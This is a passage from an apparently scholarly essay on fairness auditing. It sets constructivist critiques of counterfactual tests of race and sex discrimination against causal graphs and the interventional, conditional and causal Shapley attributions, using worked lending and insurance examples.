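Kohler-Hausmann's own objection would stand even if people could change their race at will. She starts from social constructivism, the view that racial categories arose from slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation and still consist of social relations and meanings. On this view, skin colour and names are signs by which people recognise the category. She argues that researchers who treat race as something they can change while all else stays the same mistake the signs for the category.

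She imagines an island where Royals wear purple capes, carry sticks and hold the best jobs, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist could take away a Royal's cape and see whether people still stepped aside. This would show that people respond to capes, but not why the gesture is one of deference or why those who step aside also lose out elsewhere.

Kohler-Hausmann's title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy goes around New York made up as a white man and is given a free newspaper. Without the make-up he would have had to pay, so the counterfactual is true. A similar counterfactual would be true of a shopkeeper who favoured people without freckles, but that would be odd or unkind without being the same sort of discrimination. She therefore calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's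 term for words that describe and judge at once. She defines an act as discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way.

Applying this definition requires an account of what the category consists of and a theory of what is fair given that account. She deliberately provides neither, so an auditor who accepts her argument still has no procedure to follow.

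*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the argument to causal graphs. It challenges modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one equation in a model and leave the others as they were. Every use of do(A = 1) and every separation of direct from indirect effects relies on this assumption. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it fails when the relation between two things is constitutive, meaning that one is part of what makes the other what it is. For example, hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than causing it in the way a thrown rock causes a window to break.

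Their main analogy is religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and believing in papal infallibility. Modularity allows the analyst to change the first effect so that all Catholics attend synagogue on Saturdays instead, while "Catholic" keeps its meaning and its other effects. One Catholic can skip Mass without changing Catholicism, but if all Catholics went to synagogue instead, the religion would no longer be the same.

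Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that the direct arrow from sex to admission gets its moral importance from wider social patterns. Suppose an admissions officer rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be unfair, but it would become a matter for discrimination law only if society also steered people with such earlobes into some careers and away from others. For sex, the graph draws these wider patterns as indirect effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the direct arrow and these supposed effects cannot be independent.

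### Whether department choice is an effect of sex

In a variant of the earlier admissions model, A = 1 for men, M = 1 for the sciences, and U_M and U_Y are random numbers between 0 and 1, as before.

- M = 1 if U_M < 0.5 + 0.2A
- Ŷ = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.6M + 0.1AM

The humanities admit 10% of applicants of either sex. The sciences admit 80% of men and 70% of women. Overall, 59% of men and 40% of women get in, a gap of 19 percentage points.

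If department choice is an effect of sex, the analysis is routine. If the committee had treated the women as men, 45% of them would have got in, so the direct effect is 5 points and the other 14 come through department. A university that regards department choice as fair would have to justify only the 5-point direct effect. The model also predicts that 52% of women would get in if they applied to the sciences as often as men do, because the first equation would change but the second, with its 10-point penalty, would not.

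Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would question that last step. They say mathematics is "a male-y thing", partly because more men apply to study it and partly because people associate it with men. Suppose the committee marks women down in the sciences for that reason. If women applied as often as men, the penalty might disappear, and 59% would get in. The penalty might also survive as the committee's private dislike, but it would then have a different meaning. Calculating the 52% figure requires assuming that application patterns can change completely without changing what it means to be a woman who applies to study science.

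Part of this difficulty is an ordinary modelling problem. An analyst could add a variable for the share of women among science applicants, draw an arrow from it to the committee's attitude, and correct the forecast. The 5-point direct effect is also less affected by this difficulty than the forecast, since it can be read as describing how the committee would treat each applicant while society stays as it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can differ from the pattern of their category, but reply that a causal graph is meant to describe general dependencies, not a collection of individuals.

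The constitutive claim is harder to accommodate because it concerns what counts as acting on sex. In the original admissions model, the committee looked only at department, yet men's admission rate was still 14 points higher. If department choice is an effect of sex, that committee ignored sex. But if department choice is part of what sex is as a social status, a university that admits a larger share of applicants to typically male fields may be acting on sex even though it never looks at an applicant's sex. Admissions data could not show which description is correct, since both imply the same rates.

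The constitutive description also does not establish that the university acted wrongly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that a practice can act on sex without being wrongful, so someone still has to argue about what universities owe their applicants. Path-specific fairness already asks people to judge each path. On the constitutive view, the analyst also makes an earlier judgement when deciding where the attribute stops and its effects begin.

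Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman give the example, which Weinberger also discusses, of an employer who fires a man for being married to a man. Had he been a woman married to a man, he would have kept his job, which suggests sex discrimination. Had he been a woman married to a woman, he would still have lost it, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. Both counterfactuals are true, so choosing between them requires a view on whether expectations about whom one marries are part of the social category of sex.

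### Counterfactuals in machine learning

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make a similar criticism of counterfactual fairness. They ask what race would have to be for a modeller to switch it. Racial sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is nothing to switch. Constructivists hold that race cannot be detached from its social setting. Perhaps only the idea of race as a physical attribute would allow the switch, and Kasirzadeh and Smart regard that idea as scientifically outdated.

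They are partly wrong to say that the criterion keeps everything else about a person the same, because the formula they quote lets everything downstream of race change. They make a better point when they ask how a modeller knows what is not downstream of race. The law school model, for example, assumes a trait called knowledge that is independent of race. If race partly consists of unequal access to schooling, it is hard to say what that trait would be.

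They also argue that counterfactuals are vague. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true if Y happens in the worlds most like ours in which X does, but people disagree about which similarities matter. In the lending example, a member of group 0 with C = 0 and no stable job has a 20% chance of a loan. If she were in group 1 with the same job record, her chance would be 25%. If her employment could change too but her background draw for jobs stayed the same, her chance would be 45%, under the earlier assumption of a single draw.

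Kasirzadeh and Smart offer a checklist of questions for modellers who use counterfactuals, rather than a ban on using them. The questions include which theory of race the modeller has adopted, whom they consulted, and whether the answer holds under a different choice of similar worlds. The same questions apply to path-specific methods because, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes, these methods still switch race between white and black at the top of a diagram and follow the effects down.

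### Studying the perceived attribute

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose to study perceptions of race instead of race itself. The unit is the decision-maker, and the treatment is the race the decision-maker perceives. Greiner's blog post *Timing Is Everything* suggests dating the treatment to the moment of first perception. Together, these proposals answer both statistical objections. An experimenter can change what an employer perceives without changing any applicant, and an analyst may hold fixed whatever happened before that moment.

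This approach leaves out everything that happened earlier. For the bank, group membership would have a 5-point effect, and the study would exclude the 16 points that come through jobs. Greiner and Rubin accept this, and say that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". The approach may suit a claim against one lender, but it cannot describe how disadvantage builds up. Weinberger points out that one cannot simply replace race with perceived race in a larger graph, because the present employer's perception had no influence on the applicant's schooling.

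For some decisions, there is also no moment when the decision-maker first perceives race. Kohler-Hausmann's example is a police department deciding where to send its officers, since its commanders have always known which neighbourhoods are Black.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, also question whether perceiving race can be separated from the assumptions it prompts. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone may see that the person is Black and assume that they are poor or have a criminal record. If such assumptions are part of perceiving race, a researcher who supplies identical records for people of different races removes some of the effect under study. If they are separate, the researcher needs to explain why. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suspect that many researchers equalise records because they believe people with the same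 record deserve the same treatment. They want researchers to state and defend that belief because, though reasonable, it is a moral one.

A constructivist can keep much of the proposal. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2022) models decision-makers who use what they observe about a person both to place that person in a racial category and to make decisions. In this model, discrimination is acting on perceived identity. Applying this definition requires a measure of how differently decision-makers perceive the people being compared, which a column of recorded race does not provide.

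### Race as a bundle of elements

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, agree that race is a social construct but reach the opposite conclusion to Kohler-Hausmann. If race is made of many elements, researchers can study the ones that can change, such as neighbourhood, dialect or name. In the lending example, they could study the effect of having a stable job rather than the effect of race as a whole.

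Treating race as a bundle of elements makes many studies possible, but it gives up a single effect of race, and Sen and Wasow say little about what belongs in the bundle. Weinberger objects that a name on a job application matters because employers infer something about the applicant's race from it, so the name is a proxy for race, not part of it. Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one element may change how the others work. For example, a high school diploma may mean something different to employers depending on the applicant's race, because they know that school quality has differed by race. The effect of one element in today's bundle therefore may not predict what would happen if society changed several elements.

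### Changing the signal

Weinberger's own proposal distinguishes race from its signals. Let S be a signal that reliably tracks the attribute A. The experimenter changes S to the value it would have had if A were different, then observes the decision. Experiments that swap names on applications work this way. The applicant's race stays the same, but the new name signals a different race, so the result is evidence about race and not merely about names.

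He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. The value placed on authenticity is a social convention, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but a researcher can change what the catalogue says. Authenticity is more than a catalogue entry, so a category can be socially constructed without being identical to its signals. On the island of the Royals, lending a commoner a cape and stick would be a good test of whether pedestrians treat commoners worse, even though it would not explain the hierarchy.

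This answers the charge that counterfactual tests must treat race as biological. It works less well when there are many signals. In one example, academics restaged the first US presidential debate of 2016 with the sexes reversed and the words and gestures copied. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the original, partly because he smiled so much. A fairer test might change the smiling too, since people judge a smile differently in men and women. But then it might have to change the other gestures as well. Weinberger concedes that when there is no clear limit to what must change, the causal question loses its meaning. He also concedes that his method cannot separate race from class.

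Kohler-Hausmann and Weinberger agree more than their language suggests. She accepts that experiments of this kind can provide evidence of discrimination, and he accepts that choosing which signals to change involves moral and sociological judgement. They disagree about what the counterfactual contributes. Weinberger holds that a claim of racial discrimination is hard to sustain if the person would have been treated the same whatever their race, and that the law needs some such test to distinguish racial discrimination from mere dislike of an individual. He seems right about narrow decisions like screening applications. Her argument is stronger when the same test is used to define discrimination by a whole police department.

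### The graph as a stated convention

Defenders of causal graphs can also concede that the boundary a graph draws between sex and department choice is a decision about how to describe the situation, not a discovery. Others may dispute that decision, for example by redrawing a mediator as a confounder or declaring a path unfair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann welcome this openness to dispute.

This reply no longer claims that the split between direct and indirect effects is simply a fact about the world, and it treats the bank's 5 and 16 points as the result of a convention. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the reply still falls short, because the arrows in an ordinary causal graph cannot show that one thing is part of another. They propose additional diagrams that show what a category consists of, but they do not work out how to calculate anything from them.

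The omission may not matter much for an audit of the present rule. An auditor could hold the bank accountable for 21 points whether they consider unequal employment part of group membership or an unfair effect of it. The difference between these views matters more for predicting the effects of reforms, because the analyst has to assume that group membership will work the same way once employment is equal.

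### Whether the criticism reaches attribution

The manipulability objection does not apply to feature attribution that is used only to explain the model's behavior. The bank's model represents group membership as a 0 or a 1 in one column. An auditor can change that value without changing the job column, even if group membership and job cannot be separated in the people the data describe.

Dividing the bank's gap among its inputs attributed 5 points to group membership. The constitutive objection applies once the auditor calls this share the influence of race. Treating the share as everything that group membership contributes assumes that jobs are not part of what group membership is. A causal graph makes a similar assumption, but shows it as an arrow that a critic can point to. Kasirzadeh and Smart's checklist includes the question of what a modeller loses by turning race into a variable,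 which also applies here.

Tests that look beyond the attribute's own column are less exposed to this objection. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) defends the "inspector" described earlier, arguing that a model's reasoning should not depend on group membership even indirectly. But the inspector learns from one recorded label per person. If a form lists a woman as white, the inspector would treat her as white even if every lender she met took her for Latina. And on Kohler-Hausmann's account, someone must still argue that any difference the inspector finds is wrong.

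## What an attribution to the protected attribute measures

To compute a Shapley value, the software has to estimate what the model would predict from only some of its inputs, such as an applicant's group. The model needs a value for every input, so the software must fill in the others, such as job and region. The values it uses determine what the attribution to group means. Researchers disagree about how to choose them, and much of the dispute between the causal and attribution views is about this choice.

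### Three ways to fill in unrevealed inputs

Let S be the set of inputs revealed so far, x_S their values for this applicant, f the model and v(S) the average prediction.

- Interventional Shapley values draw the missing inputs from the data as a whole, whatever the revealed ones are: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- Conditional Shapley values draw them from people who share the revealed values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
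- Causal Shapley values use the values that the missing inputs would take if someone set the revealed ones by intervention: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

In the lending example, the bank approves 47.5% of all applicants. Suppose the software has revealed only that an applicant belongs to group 1.

| Version | Share assumed to have a stable job | Average prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 50% (all applicants) | 50.0% | 2.5 points |
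| Conditional | 72% (actual members of group 1) | 59.8% | 12.3 points |
| Causal | 70% (all applicants, if they belonged to group 1) | 58.0% | 10.5 points |

The conditional version also fills in region from group 1, which adds a little more. The name "interventional" can mislead, because the intervention changes the columns of the model's input, not anything about the applicant. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, which is almost never true of real applicants' records.

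The original SHAP paper defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it by sampling from the data as a whole, so for years much of the software computed a different quantity from the one the theory described. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for models built from decision trees, default to the interventional version. An auditor who accepts the default has therefore chosen the interventional version, perhaps without knowing it.

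### The case for the interventional version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the theory was wrong. Their simplest example is a model f = x₁ that takes a second input, x₂, but never uses it. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal in the data.

For a person with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so the two inputs share the difference of ½. If the software reveals x₂ first, the conditional version averages only over people with x₂ = 1. They all have x₁ = 1 too, so the average prediction rises to 1 and x₂ gets the whole ½. In the other order, x₁ gets the whole ½. Averaging the two orders gives each input ¼, and in general the unused input, x₂, gets x₁/2 − ¼. The interventional version gives x₂ zero, because it draws x₁ from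 the whole data, which leaves the average at ½ whatever x₂ is.

If x₂ were race, the conditional version would give race a nonzero attribution even though the model doesn't use it. Janzing and colleagues avoid this by distinguishing a person's real features from the model's inputs. Jobs may depend on group in the world, but an analyst can set the input for either one without changing the other. Setting some inputs and drawing the rest from their usual joint distribution gives exactly the interventional formula, so the only causal knowledge required is that inputs cause outputs.

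Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) use a similar case in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* to argue that the interventional version is the right one in court. In their example, a tool predicts reoffending from previous convictions alone, and convictions are associated with race. They say a convict who asks how the tool reached its result should learn that it used the convictions, and the explanation should attribute nothing to race.

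An experiment supports using the interventional version to find out how to change a model's output. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and set the top ones to their average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one, because some inputs that ranked high under the conditional version had little or no effect on the model.

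### Why it registers only direct effects

The convict's lawyer might also ask how much of the sentence is due to the effect of race through the convictions. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the interventional version cannot answer this. Revealing one input never changes how the software fills in the others, so the result cannot include any effect that one input has through another.

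Their example is bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. Season affects temperature, and temperature affects how many people hire bicycles. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 hires. The interventional version gave nearly the same explanation for both days, attributing the predictions to temperature. It didn't account for 13 degrees being cool for October and mild for December.

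Suppose a model predicts 100 extra hires for every degree above the yearly average and does not use the date. One day is 7 degrees warmer than that average, and 5 of those degrees are normal for the season. The interventional version credits temperature with all 700 extra hires. The causal version averages over both orders. Season gets 500 if it comes first and nothing if temperature comes first, so it averages 250, which leaves 450 for temperature. An "asymmetric" causal version uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, so season gets the full 500.

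Heskes and colleagues work out the general case for a model βx₂ that ignores x₁. Both inputs have mean zero, and the mean of x₂ given x₁ is αx₁. They hold the data fixed and vary only the assumed causal structure. This table gives the credit x₁ receives.

| Causal structure | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Causal, causes first | Total effect of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: x₁ affects x₂ | 0 | ½βαx₁ | ½βαx₁ | βαx₁ | βαx₁ |
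| Fork: x₂ affects x₁ | 0 | ½βαx₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confounder: something else affects both | 0 | ½βαx₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interventional attribution is the same in every row, and so is the conditional one, because both use only the model and the data. The interventional attribution is correct in the fork and the confounder but misses the whole effect in the chain, and the conditional attribution is wrong in all the rows. Only the causal version with causes first gives the total effect in every row. The ordinary causal version gives half of the total effect in the chain, although Heskes and colleagues describe the method as explaining total effects.

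They still prefer the ordinary version in many settings, partly because revealing causes first makes the result unstable. Their example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and the output is 1, each input is attributed ¼. Adding an arrow of zero strength from x₁ to x₂ leaves the ordinary causal values unchanged, but changes the causes-first values to 0 for x₁ and ½ for x₂.

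That example shows a problem more serious for discrimination than jumpy attributions. If x₁ is the protected attribute, changing it reverses the decision for every person, yet it gets no credit because half the reversals go one way and half the other. A causes-first attribution measures an average effect, and that average can be zero even when counterfactual fairness, which concerns individuals, fails completely.

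The causal version also needs a causal graph, though Heskes and colleagues ask only for a partial order, such as season before weather, and a judgement about whether inputs at the same level share a hidden cause or influence each other. Their method gives the interventional values if the auditor assumes that every association among the inputs comes from hidden causes, and the conditional values if the auditor assumes that all the inputs influence each other. On their account, an auditor who uses either of these other versions to explain outcomes in the world has also made a causal assumption, usually an implausible one.

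*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), which calls causal Shapley values "do-Shapley values", takes the graph and equations either from experts or from an algorithm that learns them from data. It tests its estimates against "true" values that are true only of the learned model. If an arrow in the graph points the wrong way, the attribution will be wrong even if the computation is exact.

### The red car calculation

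An attribution and a causal effect lead to opposite conclusions about the hypothetical car insurer described by Kusner and colleagues. Let race A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let aggressiveness U follow a standard normal distribution. A driver's preference for red cars is X = A + U, and the accident outcome is Y = U. Race therefore affects the choice of car but not accidents.

An insurer that fits a linear regression to X and A gets the model x − a, which equals U exactly. If it leaves race out and uses X alone, it gets 0.8x − 0.4. The slope is the variance of U divided by the variance of X, or 1/1.25, and the constant makes the average prediction zero.

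| | x − a | 0.8x − 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional attribution to race | +0.5 for group 0, −0.5 for group 1 | 0 for everyone |
| Change in prediction if a driver's race went from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gap between the groups' average predictions | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.2 |

In the first model, changing race from 0 to 1 raises both x and a by 1, and the two changes cancel. In the second, x still rises by 1, but nothing offsets it. For two drivers of average aggressiveness (U = 0), one from each group, the first model predicts 0 for both. The second predicts −0.4 for the driver from group 0 and 0.4 for the driver from group 1. It therefore charges the driver from group 1 more, even though the two are equally careful and race gets an attribution of zero for both.

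If any causal influence of the protected attribute is unfair, only 0.8x − 0.4 discriminates, whereas if weight on the attribute is the test, only x − a does. Under path-specific fairness, the result depends on which paths are considered unfair, because x − a has a direct effect of −1 and an effect of +1 through the car. If both paths are unfair, the two effects cancel and x − a is acceptable. If only the direct path is unfair, x − a fails and 0.8x − 0.4 passes, though it is hard to see why anyone would defend the path through the car, since the colour has no bearing on accidents except as a sign of aggressiveness.

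Both models would fail the test proposed by Mougan and colleagues, who train an "inspector" to predict people's group from their attributions. The inspector's only input here is the attribution to the car, which is x − 0.5 in one model and 0.8 times that in the other, and its AUC is 0.76 in both cases. The first model would fail even though its predictions have the same distribution in both groups.

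The averaging remedy of Grabowicz and colleagues works badly here. Averaging race out of x − a gives x − 0.5, so a change of race now moves the prediction by one point, more than if the insurer had simply deleted race. They assume that no unmeasured factor affects both an input and the outcome, but aggressiveness affects both. An insurer could not tell from the attributions that this assumption had failed.

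Not all causal versions of the Shapley value give the auditor the right answer. The version that puts causes first gives race 0 in the first model and ±0.4 in the second, which matches the effects of race. The ordinary causal version gives race −0.25 for group 1 and +0.25 for group 0 in the first model, and +0.2 for group 1 and −0.2 for group 0 in the second. An auditor who ranked the two insurers by the size of the ordinary values would report the first insurer, even though it is the fair one.

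Even so, x − a may be objectionable because it uses race explicitly, which the law may forbid however good the reason. Kohler-Hausmann would also ask whether a taste for certain cars is an effect of race or part of what people take race to be, which can't be answered from either calculation.

### The lending gap under each version

The causal decomposition split the bank's 24.6-point gap into a direct part of 5 points, an indirect part of 16 points and a spurious part of 3.6 points. The earlier attribution of that gap to the bank's inputs used the interventional version of feature attribution, and the other versions divide the same gap quite differently.

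| Version | Group | Job | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 5 | 17.6 | 2 |
| Conditional | 13.7 | 9.3 | 1.6 |
| Causal | 13 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Causal, causes first | 21 | 0 | 3.6 |

In the last row, group gets its total effect of 21 points and region gets the spurious 3.6. Jobs get zero because, once group and region are known, the remaining variation in applicants' job records comes from individual luck or merit, which averages out within each group. The first row correctly isolates the direct effect. The 13 and 13.7 in the middle come from averaging orders in which group gets credit for jobs with orders in which it does not, so they do not correspond to any effect defined earlier.

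A bank accused of discrimination would naturally publish the first row and its critics the last, though both rows contain correctly computed Shapley values. Popoola and Sheppard criticize SHAP for dividing credit between protected attributes and their proxies in a way that is technically correct but socially misleading. *Decomposing Discrimination* found that SHAP could not detect the part of a racial gap in mortgage denials that operated through applicants' finances.

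The 1.6-point difference between the interventional and causal splits arises only because region affects jobs. If the probability of a stable job depended only on group, as 0.3 + 0.4A, then 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 would have one. The attribution would be 5 points to group, 0.4 × 40 = 16 to jobs and 0.1 × 20 = 2 to region, and the direct, indirect and spurious parts would also be 5, 16 and 2.

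The match between the attribution and the causal answer depends on the causal graph, so an auditor can't skip the graph and rely on the attribution alone. Here are three ways the same records could have come about.

| What links group to the other inputs | Attribution (group, job, region) | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group affects jobs, and merely goes together with region | 5, 16, 2 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
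| Group affects both, because families of each group could settle only in certain regions | 5, 16, 2 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Group affects region, but parents' country of origin determines group and affects jobs | 5, 16, 2 | 5 | 2 | 16 |

The total effect of group is 21 points in the first account, 23 in the second and 7 in the third. The attribution is identical in all three, and the conditional version would be too, since the model and the data are the same. The only part of the total effect that stays the same is the direct effect of 5 points. For the rest of the gap, the attribution identifies the column through which it reaches the decision, but the causal graph is needed to tell whether group membership caused the difference in that column.

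### What a zero means

An audit can find no attribution to the protected attribute even when the attribute makes a difference. The second insurer's model already shows this for the interventional version. The conditional version registers associations, but it can fail in the same way, as Mougan and colleagues show with a counterexample that covers both versions.

Let x₁ take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and let the protected attribute be x₁², so it is 4 when x₁ is ±2 and 1 when x₁ is ±1. The model β₀ + β₁x₁ does not use the attribute, so the interventional attribution to it is zero. The conditional attribution is also zero, because positive and negative values of x₁ balance among people with the same attribute value, so learning the attribute does not change the average prediction.

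The predictions still depend on the attribute, since they are β₀ ± 2β₁ in one group and β₀ ± β₁ in the other. If β₁ is positive and a lender approves everyone above β₀ + 1.5β₁, it approves half of the first group and none of the second. It is unusual for a protected attribute to mark people at both extremes of a scale, and attributing the yes-or-no decision instead of the score would make the conditional value non-zero. But auditors often explain the score, before a cut-off is applied. The guarantee that Mougan and colleagues proved for linear models does not apply here, because it requires independent inputs.

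Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, but it still received a non-zero conditional attribution because it is correlated with features the model used. They suggest that conditional attributions could similarly reveal when a model depends on an excluded protected attribute through proxies, though they add that plain correlation analysis could do this too.

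The bank that approves applicants with probability 0.275 + 0.4M, using jobs alone, has a gap of 17.6 points. In the conditional version, whichever of group and job comes first gets the whole gap, so averaging over the two orders gives group 8.8 points. Michiels and colleagues would split this into an interventional part of zero and a part of 8.8 due to dependence between the inputs. This split helps because one audit can then show both that the bank doesn't use group and that its decisions are correlated with group. But 8.8 points is neither the gap nor the effect of group on loans, and the dependence between the inputs may not be causal.

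The figure is also easy to change. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when an auditor includes a redundant column. Suppose the file has a second column that always matches group, such as a code for the language of the application form. Each of the three inputs now comes first in a third of the orderings, so group, its copy and job get 5.9 points each. The protected attribute's share has fallen by a third, although the bank has not changed any decisions. If the auditor counts the copy's points as part of group's, the share rises to 11.7 points instead.

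### Attributing the gap to paths

An input can both affect the prediction itself and transmit the influence of another variable. One remedy is to divide the gap among paths in the causal graph rather than among inputs, as Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) do in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*. They first list every path that links the protected attribute to the prediction and can carry an association, which excludes paths blocked by a collider. They then use Shapley values to divide the gap among these paths.

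Their motivating case is the higher rate of hospital admission with COVID-19 among some ethnic minorities in the United States. A main reason was access to care, which is affected by both poverty and lack of food. An attribution to inputs would assign the difference to access, but poverty and lack of food call for different policies.

For the bank, a division by path has four parts:

- 5 points through the group term in the rule
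- 16 points from group through jobs
- 2 points through region directly
- 1.6 points through region and then jobs

The interventional attribution merges the second and fourth parts, and the standard causal split merges the third and fourth. A regulator might object to every effect of group and to the bank's use of region, but accept that people from some regions have better jobs. For this regulator, the first three parts are unfair, and they total 23 points. Neither of the coarser splits would give that total.

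Pan and colleagues deliberately include the non-causal paths, because the effects along causal paths alone do not add up to the gap. They also allow for arrows whose direction the data cannot determine. A path with such an arrow can still receive its share of the gap, but it is then unclear whether that share is an effect of the attribute. The method therefore still needs a graph, though it makes the result's dependence on that graph visible.

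*Shapley Flow* (2020) credits each arrow in the causal graph. In one example from census data on income, age seemed unimportant under every method that credited inputs. Crediting the arrows showed that age raised the prediction by some routes and lowered it by others. An auditor concerned with age discrimination would want to know that, particularly if one of the routes was unfair.

A simpler alternative keeps the inputs and restricts the order in which they are revealed. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes revealing the accepted mediators before the protected attribute, so that the attribute gets credit only for what the mediators leave unexplained. This is meant to measure what Kilbertus and colleagues called unresolved discrimination. In tests on invented admissions data, the ordinary Shapley values for sex were non-zero for both fair and unfair processes, so they could not be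 used to distinguish the two.

Restricting the order works less well with conditional filling, which the original proposal uses. If the bank's jobs and regions both count as accepted, group gets 4 points instead of the 5 the rule gives it. Job and region together are evidence about an applicant's group, so revealing them first gives them credit for part of the group's own influence. The same point was lost when the bank deleted the group column and retrained. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, found several other cases in which restricting the order gives counterintuitive attributions.

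### What an audit can rest on

A non-zero interventional attribution to the protected attribute is good evidence that the model responds to that column. An auditor with access to the model can get the same evidence more simply by changing the column for each applicant and rerunning the model. This avoids averaging over feature orders and gives an answer for each person. For the insurer's model x − a, the output changes by −1 for every applicant.

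Both procedures can mislead when they create records that no real applicant could have. If an auditor changes the sex in a census record but leaves "husband" in another column, the model has to extrapolate, and its output may be a poor guide to how it treats real people. Kumar and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this with a model that discriminates on realistic records but detects the odd combinations the software generates and does not discriminate on those. Popoola and Sheppard add that minority groups are more exposed to misleading results even when nobody intends to deceive, because there are fewer real records near theirs. Comparing real applicants who differ in group but match on the other inputs is a useful check where enough of them exist.

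Attributions are also less stable than their reported precision implies. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that they can stand in for one another, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and free of ties. For two interchangeable inputs, retraining with a different random seed reverses their order half the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. In one of their examples, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, and the main reason given for a refusal could change with the random seed.

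They conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable under collinearity. This is right for claims about a lender's data or methods in general, but it matters less for a complaint about one model that has already refused someone, because the attribution correctly describes that model even if another training run would have given a different result. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models brings reversals below 1%, but this method reports ties and describes a collection of models rather than the one that assessed the applicant. For auditors who prefer the conditional version, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides confidence intervals for an average measure of importance, which existing packages lacked.

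An attribution is still not evidence of how group membership affected people's lives. Sarpong and Commey observe that most attributions become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Auditors should at least report how they filled in the missing inputs, which columns they counted, and whether they explained scores or decisions. In the lending example, readers would then know whether "the contribution of group" meant 5, 13 or 21 points.

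When the two sides still disagree, the useful test depends on what they disagree about. If the bank denies using group at all, changing the group column will settle the dispute. If the bank says that legitimate inputs account for the whole gap, an auditor can test whether decisions still depend on group among people with the same legitimate inputs. The two sides must first agree on which inputs are legitimate. Ferrara describes a version of this test for rankings whose scoring rule is secret. It takes the parts of the ranking and the protected attribute that the legitimate inputs can't predict, then checks whether they are associated. The bank's present rule would fail such a test, given enough data, and the rule that uses jobs alone would pass.

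Neither test can settle a dispute over whether group membership caused the difference in an input. Suppose the second insurer replies that race has no influence on taste in cars, and that its customers of that race all live in one region where everyone likes red. The records and attributions would be the same as before, but the verdicts would be reversed. Changing a driver's race would now leave their car the same, so 0.8x − 0.4 would not change and x − a would fall by 1. To find out who is right, someone would need to compare people of that race who live elsewhere with people of the other group who live in the region, and see whether the taste for red cars follows race or region. If the insurer's files contain no such people, reanalysing the files cannot answer the question.

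## Whether path effects can be estimated from existing records

The dispute over the second insurer concerned drivers who were missing from its files. Even with records of every kind of applicant, an auditor may be unable to work out the direct and indirect effects of group membership. A causal quantity is identified if all the causal models that fit the stated assumptions and would produce the same records give the same value for it. If the models give different values, more records of the same kind cannot show which value is correct.

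### The assumptions and the formula

Direct and indirect effects for whole groups are identified if four conditions hold among people with the same confounder values C:

- No unrecorded factor links group membership with the decision.
- No unrecorded factor links group membership with the mediators.
- No unrecorded factor affects both the mediators and the decision.
- The groups overlap, so that the relevant combinations of mediators and confounders occur in both.

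Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) note in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* that the standard fairness model assumes no hidden confounding. An analyst who only sorts columns into confounders and mediators has therefore already made the first three assumptions, perhaps without noticing.

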